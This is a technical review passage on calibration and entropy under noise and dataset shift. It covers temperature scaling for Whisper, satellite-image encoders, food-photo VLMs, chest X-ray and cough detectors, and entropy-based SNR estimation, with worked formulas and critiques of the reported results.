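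Whisper's confidence scores were well calibrated but did not separate correct tokens from wrong ones well. When the confidence threshold was set so that the share of wrong tokens accepted equaled the share of correct tokens rejected, both shares were about 25%, even at high SNRs. Random guessing would give 50%.

Raw Whisper probabilities can still help an editor. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) used the token probabilities of a larger model, Whisper-Large-v3, to mark doubtful words in transcripts of seven Russian lectures. Marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the wrong ones, not counting words missing from the transcripts.

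### A temperature for suspect tokens

Huo and colleagues wanted to soften confident mistakes without changing the tokens that were already well calibrated. Their method has two steps:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability that a token is an overconfident error, and flags the token if this is at least 0.5.
2. Another small network gives each flagged token its own temperature. All other tokens keep a temperature of 1.

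The temperature of a flagged token is

$$T_i = 1 + \ln(1 + e^{u_i})$$

where $u_i$ is the output of the second network. An output of −3 gives a temperature of 1.05, 0 gives 1.69, and 3 gives 4.05. The temperature is always above 1, so the method can only lower the confidence of a top-ranked token.

Both networks use the same information about each token: its confidence, its lead over the second-ranked token, the entropy, the five highest logits, the token's identity and its position. They also use a summary of the sound in the first three seconds of the clip. Huo and colleagues trained the two networks together on audiobook recordings with the same type of noise, using only SNRs from −18 to −5 dB. The system has 3.4 million parameters, and Whisper itself does not change.

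Over the SNR range used in training, the selective method reduced the ECE on the R-SPIN sentences from 0.086 to 0.036. Huo and colleagues also searched for the best single temperature at each SNR, which requires knowing the SNR, but this reduced the ECE only to 0.082. The selective method can at least partly distinguish a confident mistake from a correct token with similar logits in the same noise, which a single temperature per noise level cannot do, because it also uses the sound and the identity of the token.

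Choosing which tokens to soften appears to matter more than adjusting how much to soften each one. When all flagged tokens in a sentence shared one temperature, the ECE was 0.040 and the share of overconfident errors was 6.5%, compared with 6.6% when each token had its own temperature.

The results for narrower bands are less favourable:

| SNR in dB | ECE, unscaled | ECE, selective | NCE, unscaled | NCE, selective | Overconfident errors, unscaled | Overconfident errors, selective |
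|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.177 | 0.139 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 | −0.024 | 0.112 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 | −0.893 | −0.051 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

In the noisiest band, the method more than halved the share of overconfident errors, but the NCE stayed slightly negative. Between −5 and 0 dB, the ECE doubled. Huo and colleagues call the effect in the middle of the range mild, but this is where word errors start to climb and where Whisper was well calibrated without help. The method can only lower confidence, so the likely cause is that it softened too many correct tokens. The classifier makes this mistake often, since only about 30% of the tokens it flags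 are overconfident errors, while it catches about 70% of the errors. (Huo and colleagues also write that the share of flagged tokens in training closely matched the true share of overconfident errors. If so, the two percentages would have to be equal, so these figures cannot all describe the same data.)

The table also shows that the overall ECE of 0.036 after scaling understates the calibration error within individual noise bands, since every band from −18 to −5 dB has an ECE of at least 0.052. The overall ECE can be lower only if errors in opposite directions cancel. When tokens from different noise levels share a confidence bin, underconfidence at −6 dB can offset overconfidence at −17 dB. Scaling reduced ECE by 10%, 45% and 44% within the bands, compared with 58% for the whole range. For a user whose recordings all have similar noise, results should be closer to the figures for the individual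 bands.

Training and testing also used the same type of noise, so it is unclear how well the flags would work in traffic noise or with competing voices.

### Entropy as an input to the classifier

Huo and colleagues removed the inputs one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They write that removing the uncertainty signals, entropy and the lead over the second-ranked token, "also hurts performance". But their table shows no loss from removing either one alone:

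| Inputs | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0502 |
| Without entropy | 0.0503 |
| Without the lead over the second token | 0.0502 |
| Without both | 0.0477 |
| Without the five highest logits | 0.0476 |
| Without the sound | 0.0485 |
| Without the token's identity | 0.0441 |
| Without the sound and the token's identity | 0.0457 |

Removing both signals worsened the result by 0.0025, which suggests that each can replace the other. Even this small difference may be due to chance. Removing the token's identity and the sound together worsened the result by 0.0016 less than removing the identity alone, which makes little sense unless results vary by about that much between training runs.

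Entropy may be redundant here because the networks also receive the confidence and the five highest logits. When most of the probability is on a few tokens, these inputs determine much of the entropy. The result therefore shows only that entropy adds nothing measurable to the other inputs, and entropy could still be informative about errors on its own.

### From token entropy to word confidence

Other researchers have used entropy as the confidence score itself. In *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) compared popular methods on four speech datasets. As a simple, strong baseline, they recommend scaling the logits by a learned temperature, taking the negative entropy of each token and adding up the values over the word.

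Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, converted entropy to a score between 0 and 1. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, one of their formulas is

$$F = \frac{V e^{-H} - 1}{V - 1}$$

The score is 1 when the prediction is certain and 0 when it is uniform. The term $e^{-H}$ is the lower bound on confidence derived earlier for the speaker networks, so for a large vocabulary the score is at most about equal to the confidence. A word's score was the product, mean or minimum of the scores of its parts.

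They also replaced Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1 - \sum_k p_k^\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

Tsallis entropy becomes Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Below 1, unlikely tokens count for more, which has an effect similar to a temperature above 1. An $\alpha$ of 1/3 worked best on LibriSpeech. For one recogniser on the harder test recordings, the score for detecting wrong words was 32.4 using the highest probability as the measure, 37.5 using Shannon entropy and 47.0 using Tsallis entropy.

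These scores are good for ranking words but can be badly calibrated. Changing the normalisation of the Tsallis score reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.0% to 2.9%, and it ranked words equally well.

Laptev and Ginsburg then added noise at SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB and plotted error detection, not entropy. Detection improved as the noise increased, which they suggest is because the recogniser was less certain when it made mistakes. But their measure also tends to rise when mistakes are more common, even if the ranking is no better, so the improvement is weak evidence that entropy rose.

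At 0 dB, Shannon entropy beat Tsallis entropy for one of the two recognisers. Laptev and Ginsburg think this recogniser was already uncertain enough at that noise level to need no further softening. Their explanation fits the Whisper results, since Whisper was still well calibrated around 0 dB and became severely overconfident only at SNRs they did not test.

### Does the entropy of speech recognisers rise with noise?

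The most direct evidence comes from an older type of recogniser that classifies short frames of sound. *Global SNR Estimation of Speech Signals using Entropy and Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) plots the recogniser's average entropy, which rises with noise.

For a recogniser that writes text one character at a time, the closest match is a plot in *Performance Monitoring for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Sell and Hermansky, 2019). It compares the average entropy per character in each transcript with the share of wrong characters. The test sets ranged from clean newspaper readings, with 5.7% of characters wrong, to real recordings in echoing rooms, with 70.7% wrong. Entropy rose roughly linearly with the error rate. The recogniser had some protection against overconfidence because it was trained partly on noisy speech and with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities. The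 plot does not show the entropy at a particular noise level, because its horizontal axis is the error rate and not the SNR.

Two newer systems also had higher entropy on harder recordings. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, language models that accept sound as input. Mean token entropy was about 0.10 on recordings from the European Parliament and 0.30 on CALLHOME, a collection of noisier telephone conversations. On CALLHOME, Qwen-2-Audio had a WER of 20.9% and invented content in about a fifth of its transcripts. The two datasets also differ in speaking style and in how often people talk over each other, so noise alone may not explain the difference in entropy.

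The training data can strongly affect whether entropy is informative in noise. In *Unsupervised Uncertainty Measures of Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-intrusive Speech Intelligibility Prediction*, Tu, Ma and Barker (2022) used ensembles of six recognisers to predict how many words human listeners would understand. The sentences were six-word commands from a small vocabulary, mixed with speech-shaped noise, and the reported results cover SNRs below 0 dB. They estimated each sentence's entropy from its ten best transcripts.

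| Data used for further training | WER | Correlation of negative entropy with listeners' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 49.1% | 0.788 |
| Clean commands | 32.9% | 0.444 |
| Commands with other noises | 21.0% | 0.924 |
| Commands with the test noise | 17.0% | 0.936 |

The recognisers trained further on clean commands made fewer mistakes than those trained only on audiobooks, but their entropy was a much worse predictor of what listeners could understand. Training with noise restored the relationship, even when the test used a different noise.

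Liu, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings*, found that averaging entropy over frames can obscure where the uncertainty is. They added Gaussian noise to LibriSpeech recordings and measured the entropy of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, in each frame. Entropy exceeded 40% of its maximum in most of the frames the model classified as speech, but in only a minority of those it classified as silent. A clip with long pauses can therefore have low average entropy even if the words are hard to make out.

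Their remedy for noise adjusts the network to each clip by reducing the entropy of its predictions. At the highest noise level, this lowered the WER from 75.7% to 56.5%. It also makes entropy a weaker warning of errors, because the network becomes more certain while more than half of the words may still be wrong.

*Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) plots Whisper's token entropy against the amount of training data for each language. Entropy was lower for languages with more data. None of these studies plots Whisper's entropy against noise, although its calibration above −5 dB makes an initial rise in entropy very likely as noise increases.

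An entropy curve for a recogniser also misses omitted words, a problem that does not arise in speaker identification. A recogniser produces no token, and therefore no token entropy, for a word it leaves out. If noise makes it omit the hard words and transcribe only the easy ones, mean entropy can stay low while the WER rises. Laptev and Ginsburg had to exclude missing words from their evaluation for this reason.

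### When a temperature changes the transcript

In greedy decoding, a recogniser picks the most probable token at every step. Temperature does not change which token that is, so each step starts from the same text and the transcript stays the same, even if the temperature varies from token to token. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, a 2016 paper on speech recognition, notes that greedy accuracy was the same at every temperature for this reason.

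Beam search keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities. At temperature $T$, the log-probability of a token with logit $z_k$ is

$$\ln p_k = \frac{z_k}{T} - \ln\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}$$

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of partial transcripts because the last term depends on all the logits at that step, which differ between partial transcripts. Dividing every log-probability by $T$ would not change the ranking.

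Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the most likely next token has probability 0.5, and five others have 0.1 each. After B, the only two options have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The most likely transcript starting with A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the most likely one starting with B has 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. At $T = 2$ these probabilities become 0.17 and 0.27, so a beam search that keeps both options now returns the transcript starting with B, while greedy decoding still starts with A.

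The 2016 paper found that beam search produced better transcripts at higher temperatures, but sometimes cut them short. A higher temperature usually makes each top-ranked token less probable, so each extra word lowers a transcript's score more, which favours shorter transcripts. In *Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition on Voice Search* (2017), one model worked best at a temperature of 2. In *Efficient minimum word error rate training of RNN-Transducer for end-to-end speech recognition* (2020), the best setting was 1.2. These temperatures improved the search, but the best temperature for accuracy need not be the best for calibration.

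The effect can also be very small. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a separate language model helped rank transcripts. Changing that model's temperature raised its perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token) from 34 to 135, but the WER varied only between 3.71% and 3.87% because the experimenters readjusted the language model's weight each time.

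Beam search also complicates the effect of temperature on confidence, because it may choose a token that ranks only second or third at its step if the whole transcript scores well. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, note that a token of rank $r$ cannot have a probability above $1/r$, so correct tokens below first place tend to be underconfident. For the logits 4, 2 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67 but raises the second token's from 0.12 to 0.24. Huo and colleagues' claim that a temperature above 1 never increases confidence therefore holds only for top-ranked tokens.

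Jia and Van hamme rejected temperature scaling because their recogniser was overconfident on some tokens and underconfident on others. Instead, they trained a small network on the ranks and scores from the beam search. On clean audiobooks, the network reduced the token ECE from 1.75% to 0.30% and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin from 20.0% to 4.5%.

An engineer who only wants better confidence scores can finish the transcript first and then rescale the stored logits. This leaves the text unchanged, whichever decoding method produced it.

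With sampling, by contrast, the temperature directly affects which tokens the recogniser draws. *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) describes a sampling method that maintains $B$ partial transcripts. At each step it rescales the logits, keeps the $B^2$ most probable continuations and draws $B$ of them at random. All later tokens depend on the text drawn so far, so a different draw can also change their entropy.

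## Degraded images, chest X-rays and coughs with a temperature fitted beforehand

Four studies from 2026 tested temperature scaling on satellite images, food photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of coughs. The satellite and food studies corrupted the same test images at increasing levels of severity, as Ovadia and colleagues did. The X-ray and cough studies compared two datasets, which can differ in many ways, and such a comparison cannot produce a curve across levels of severity.

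| Task | Shift | Fitted $T$ | Measures of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Simulated cloud, five severities | Not reported | ECE, NLL, Brier score |
| Food photographs | Six kinds of degradation, three severities each | 0.50 | Stated confidence, token probability, ECE |
| Chest X-rays | Two datasets | 0.75 to 0.82 | ECE, Brier score, confidence on wrong predictions |
| Coughs | Two datasets, with a $T$ for each | 8.57 and 3.62 | Mean confidence, entropy under MC dropout |

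Only the cough study reports entropy, and it gives two averages instead of a curve. For the other tasks, confidence and ECE provide only indirect evidence.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They froze the encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top, using four datasets of satellite and aerial scenes with 10 to 45 classes. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last used random filters as a baseline.

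The simulated clouds covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Without scaling, the mean ECE of the two main groups was:

| Encoders trained on | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
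| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The experimenters fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and did not adjust it afterward. At severity 3, scaling raised the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 in the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 in the photograph group.

Some individual encoders changed by more than these averages, in both directions. At severity 3, scaling raised the ECE of ten encoders and lowered that of six. The largest increase was 0.069, for Swin-Tiny, and the largest decrease was 0.066, for Prithvi. Without Swin-Tiny, scaling would hardly have changed the average for the photograph group.

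A temperature above 1 should reduce the ECE of a heavily overconfident network, so the encoders whose ECE rose after scaling under thick cloud probably had temperatures below 1 on at least some datasets. Swin-Tiny fits this explanation. It had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, and scaling lowered its ECE slightly at severity 1 but raised it by 0.083 at severity 5.

Scaling looks more effective by NLL than by ECE. For Prithvi at severity 3, it lowered NLL by 3.28 nats, but ECE was still above 0.5. Raising the correct class's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers an example's NLL by 6.9 nats, even though the prediction is still confident in the wrong class.

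Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE. Averaged over all 16 encoders, this limit is 0.69 at cloud severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5. Mean confidence was probably close to the limit, because nearly all the encoders were overconfident. It was at least 0.80 on clean images, so it fell at first but then changed little between severities 3 and 5, while accuracy dropped from 0.34 to 0.15. Simulated sensor noise lowered accuracy more, to 0.15 at severity 3 and 0.08 at severity 5, but the limits on mean confidence were 0.74 and 0.75. Entropy probably rose and then levelled off under both corruptions, as it did in the speaker network under speckle noise.

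Setting aside the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy on clean data, but the gain shrank to zero as corruption increased. Ensembles of five linear classifiers reduced the ECE of most encoders at severity 3, but the members of each ensemble shared one frozen encoder, and at severity 5 Prithvi's ensemble had a higher ECE than its single classifier. A Gaussian-process classifier, which learns a distribution over functions instead of a single function, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

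### Food photographs and stated confidence

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Its stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that it is prompted to write after its answer, and its internal confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A second small model, SmolVLM, rarely produced a number when prompted, so only its internal confidence was usable.

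The models had to name the dish in each of 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs with JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution. Most of this had little effect on accuracy, except for the most severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about chance, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its internal confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.838.

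Ferdous measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On clean photographs, Qwen scored 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. But an accuracy of 0.99 on about 100 photographs means that these figures depend on a single mistake. Conditions with more mistakes are better evidence:

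| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence was clearly more useful until the photographs became very dark, when it lost most of its value.

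Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean photographs and applied it to Qwen's stated confidence. When confidence is split between right and wrong, this temperature raises 0.90 to $0.9^2/(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)$, or 0.988. The ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs, where Qwen had been underconfident, but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

Ferdous attributes the failure to the signal, since rescaling a nearly constant number cannot add information about which answers are wrong. That explains why scaling could not separate good answers from bad ones, but the ECE increased because the temperature was below 1. A temperature above 1 would have reduced the ECE in the dark, where a stated confidence of 0.87 was already far too high.

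The direction of the scaling also accounts for four smaller failures. The ECE rose under moderate low light and under the most severe glare, motion blur and loss of resolution, so scaling made calibration worse in 5 of the 18 degraded conditions. Raising a constant confidence from 0.90 to 0.988 brings it closer to the accuracy only if the accuracy is above the midpoint, 0.944. In all five conditions it was 0.93 or lower. (These accuracies come from the main experiment, and Ferdous tested scaling in a separate run.)

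Because this temperature never touched the token logits, the result does not show whether scaling would improve Qwen's internal confidence.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital system

For *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. They tested both networks on about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. Each network made two yes-or-no predictions per image, one for pneumothorax (air around a lung) and one for pleural effusion (fluid around a lung).

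The networks were less accurate on the new images. For pneumothorax, the AUROC for telling patients with the condition from those without it fell from 0.914 to 0.836 in ResNet and from 0.935 to 0.810 in DenseNet. Temperatures fitted on CheXpert had these effects on MIMIC-CXR:

| Network and condition | $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Confidence on wrong predictions, before | After |
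|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings, by between 0.028 and 0.043, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise this rise. A temperature below 1 always raises confidence, so only the size of the increase is an empirical result. The temperature must also have lowered the entropy of the predictions.

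Confidence on wrong predictions is also not a proper scoring rule, since a network that always outputs 0.5 gets the best possible value. With scaling, the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, worsened by 0.001 to 0.005 in three settings and stayed the same in the fourth, with heavily overlapping error ranges. Scaling therefore did not help, but it did little harm overall.

The fitted temperatures were uncertain. The CheXpert validation set had only 202 usable images, and about 3.5% of them showed pneumothorax, so the fit for that condition relied on about seven positive cases. The pneumothorax calibration error that sharpening was meant to correct had also mostly disappeared on MIMIC-CXR, where ResNet's ECE was only 0.022 before any scaling, compared with 0.080 on CheXpert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the condition's higher frequency in MIMIC-CXR, 5.9%, compensated for the network's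 underconfidence.

### When clean data favour a temperature below 1

Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a network that is underconfident on clean data can absorb some shift before it becomes overconfident. Hekler and colleagues saw this in newer image networks, whose ECE fell as ImageNet photographs became more corrupted. A temperature below 1 raises the network's confidence and so removes this margin before the shift occurs.

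They found the same problem on photographs with no artificial corruption. Scaling raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. It raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 when the held-out set is small, which would prevent this problem but leave the network underconfident on clean data.

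A temperature close to 1 has little effect on calibration. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested classifiers for five types of white blood cell. Their ECE was 0.004 on images from the source they were trained on and 0.348 on images from three other sources. Because the classifiers were already well calibrated on the training source, the fitted temperature was about 1 and reduced the ECE on the other sources only to 0.315. A temperature fitted on labelled images from the new source reduced it to 0.070.

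Such a fit does not need many labels. In a follow-up test, Sharma and Tapadiva reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.100 with 16 labelled images from the new source, and to 0.088 with 32. A single temperature fitted to the new source can therefore correct a large error, but probably only if the images from that source share much the same shift. Even that may not be enough, since for Whisper the best single temperature at each noise level hardly improved calibration.

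Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) recommend adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data when labels from the new site are unavailable. They tested this on eight tasks, including the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. The added images made single networks more robust to shift but often worsened their calibration on unshifted data. For ensembles, they found that calibrating each network before averaging, without the unrelated images, worked better.

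### Coughs and a fixed cut-off

Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged only if the prediction is the most probable class. Many detectors instead raise an alarm when the probability passes a fixed cut-off. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied a cough detector that reports a cough only at a probability of 0.7 or more to Coswara, a collection of 24,322 recordings, 22% of them coughs, that volunteers made in uncontrolled conditions. They fitted the temperature on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half.

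The fitted temperature was 8.57, far higher than in the other studies. For the same network on ESC-50, a smaller and cleaner sound collection, it was 3.62. Each temperature was fitted on the type of data it was used for, so the two values show how much the best temperature can vary, but not how well a fixed temperature works when the data change.

Let $g$ be the cough logit minus the other logit. The probability of a cough after scaling is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, and it reaches a cut-off $c$ when

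$$g \ge T \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For $c = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so the temperature has no effect. For $c = 0.7$ it is 0.85, so the required gap rises from 0.85 at $T = 1$ to about 7.3 at $T = 8.57$, which corresponds to an unscaled probability of 0.9993. Most real coughs no longer passed, so recall, the share of coughs that the detector finds, fell sharply.

Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, a study of models that analyse computer logs, state the general rule: scaling a two-class output preserves decisions at 0.5 but can change them at any other cut-off. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) avoids the problem because its trigger, which decides when an assistant should make a suggestion, uses a cut-off of 0.5. Its decisions stay the same at a fitted temperature of 3.27. The table below shows the unscaled probability that an input needs to reach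 each cut-off after scaling:

| Cut-off | $T = 0.75$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | $T = 8.57$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.012 | below 0.00000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9993 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.988 | above 0.99999999 |

Below 0.5 the effect reverses. Suppose a hospital refers every X-ray with at least a 10% probability of effusion to a specialist. At $T = 0.75$, close to the temperatures fitted for effusion, an image would need an unscaled probability of at least 16% to be referred, so some patients would lose their referral even though the most probable class had not changed.

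To keep its original decisions at $T = 8.57$, the cough detector would have needed a cut-off of about 0.525. Solkhan and colleagues instead chose 0.54, which gave the best F1 score on the validation half. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of reported coughs that are real. On the test half, the results were:

| Measure | $T = 1$, cut-off 0.7 | $T = 8.57$, cut-off 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
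| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.9% |
| Precision | 50.6% | 59.9% |
| Recall | 82.8% | 70.2% |
| F1 | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy minus mean confidence | −0.165 | −0.026 |

A cut-off of 0.54 at $T = 8.57$ requires a logit gap of 1.37, the same as a cut-off of about 0.80 without scaling. If both columns use the same logits, raising the original cut-off to about 0.80 would have produced the same gains in accuracy and F1. In either case, the detector raises about 920 fewer false alarms and misses about 340 more coughs.

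The smaller confidence gap is also partly due to the new cut-off. It shrank by 0.139, of which 0.047 came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. The share of high-confidence errors also fell, from 36.3% to 21.6%, but this measure uses a fixed cut-off too, so a high temperature can reduce it without correcting any predictions. The reduction can also be uneven. On an unfamiliar logging system, the log model of Betthauser and colleagues missed 2,105 anomalies with high confidence and raised 84 high-confidence false alarms. A fitted temperature removed almost all of the false alarms from the high-confidence count but left most of the misses.

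### Does calibration make confidence rankable?

Solkhan and colleagues conclude that calibration is "necessary to make confidence rankable". In their supporting test, the scaled model gained more than 11 percentage points of accuracy when restricted to the half of the recordings on which it was most confident. But with two classes, a single temperature cannot change how the inputs rank by confidence. The most confident half contains the same recordings at $T = 1$ and $T = 8.57$, so the unscaled confidence should have been just as useful for choosing them.

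The improvement must have another cause. Solkhan and colleagues added their methods one after another, so the scaled model may also have averaged 20 passes of MC dropout, which can change the ranking. The results table gives this explanation some support. If only the cut-off had moved, about 10% of all recordings would have to have had an unscaled probability between 0.70 and 0.80, which is a lot for a network with a mean confidence of about 0.95.

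Rounding is another possibility. In 32-bit arithmetic, the larger of two probabilities becomes exactly 1 when the logit gap exceeds about 17. The mean confidence after scaling, 0.855, corresponds to a gap of about 15 before scaling, so many recordings may have been tied at 1. Dividing the logits by 8.57 would separate them again, as would ranking the recordings directly by their logits.

The study's entropy figures come from MC dropout, not temperature scaling. Mean predictive entropy was 0.451 nats for wrong predictions and 0.571 for correct ones, so the detector was on average more certain when it was wrong. Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, whereas discarding half at random would be expected to leave it unchanged.

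These figures may not describe the network without dropout. Together they imply a mean entropy of about 0.54 nats, which with two classes requires a mean confidence of at most 0.77, but the ordinary network's mean confidence was about 0.95. Dropout must have changed the probabilities considerably, although Solkhan and colleagues write that the average output with dropout closely tracked the ordinary output.

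A measure that does not use the output probabilities worked better. It takes the features just before the network's final layer and computes their distance from those of correctly detected coughs, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Among the sounds the detector reported as coughs, this distance separated real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86. However, the best cut-off on the validation half gave an F1 of 82.0% there and only 34.3% on the test half, because the reference coughs came from the validation half and were therefore unusually close to their own average.

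## Reading the noise level or the accuracy from average entropy

When average entropy rises steadily with noise, engineers can measure the network's average entropy on unlabelled inputs and use the curve to estimate how noisy the inputs are, or how often the network is wrong. This fails if the curve turns down, because one entropy value can then correspond to two noise levels.

### Estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of speech

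*Global SNR Estimation of Speech Signals using Entropy and Uncertainty Estimates* tests this with a speech recogniser, a network that gives probabilities for 1,415 speech states (sounds or parts of sounds) for every 25-millisecond frame. One intended use was deciding when a phone should switch on its camera to read the speaker's lips. The researchers trained the network on clean recordings from GRID, which contains 1,000 utterances from each of 34 speakers. They averaged the entropy over all frames of an utterance and fitted a regression from this average to the SNR, separately for each type of background noise. The noises came from DEMAND, a set of recordings of everyday places, and the SNR ranged from −10 to 30 dB.

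They also tried an estimate based on MC dropout, for which they ran the network 100 times and added up the variances of the pre-softmax outputs. To avoid the repeated passes, they trained a second network to predict this total from the sound. The table shows the mean absolute error in decibels, averaged over SNRs of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 dB. WADA is an established method that uses the distribution of the waveform's amplitudes.

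| Noise | Entropy | Dropout variance | Both | WADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 7.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Park | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Meeting | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 7.9 |

In kitchen noise, entropy did worse than always guessing 0 dB, which would give an average error of 6 dB at these five levels. This comparison is a little unfair to entropy if the regression also had to cover SNRs up to 30 dB. The paper concludes that all its estimates beat WADA, but in kitchen and park noise entropy was less accurate than WADA at every level from −5 dB upwards.

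Dropout variance may have done better because the softmax discards information. Once one state has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero however large the logits are. The variance network also had an advantage because it was trained on speech mixed with 12 other noises, whereas the entropy came from a network trained only on clean speech.

Both methods are limited because they need a separate regression for each type of noise. The same average entropy corresponds to different SNRs in a kitchen and in a meeting, so a device would have to identify the type of noise first. Changing the scaling temperature would also require new regressions.

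### Weighting parallel networks by entropy

Earlier speech researchers used entropy to decide how much weight to give each of several networks. Misra, Bourlard and Tyagi (2003), in *New Entropy Based Combination Rules in HMM/ANN Multi-Stream ASR*, trained seven networks on clean telephone recordings of spoken numbers. They described the sound in three ways: by the shape of its spectrum, by how fast that shape changes, and by how fast the change itself changes. Each network received one of the seven possible combinations of these descriptions and gave probabilities for 27 phonemes in every frame. The recogniser then used a weighted average of the seven outputs. If network $i$ has entropy $H_i$ in a frame, its weight is

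$$w_i = \frac{1/H_i}{\sum_j 1/H_j}$$

Three networks with entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2 nats would get weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A stricter version gives almost no weight to any network whose entropy is above the average for that frame. Here the average is 1.17, so the weights become 0.67, 0.33 and almost zero.

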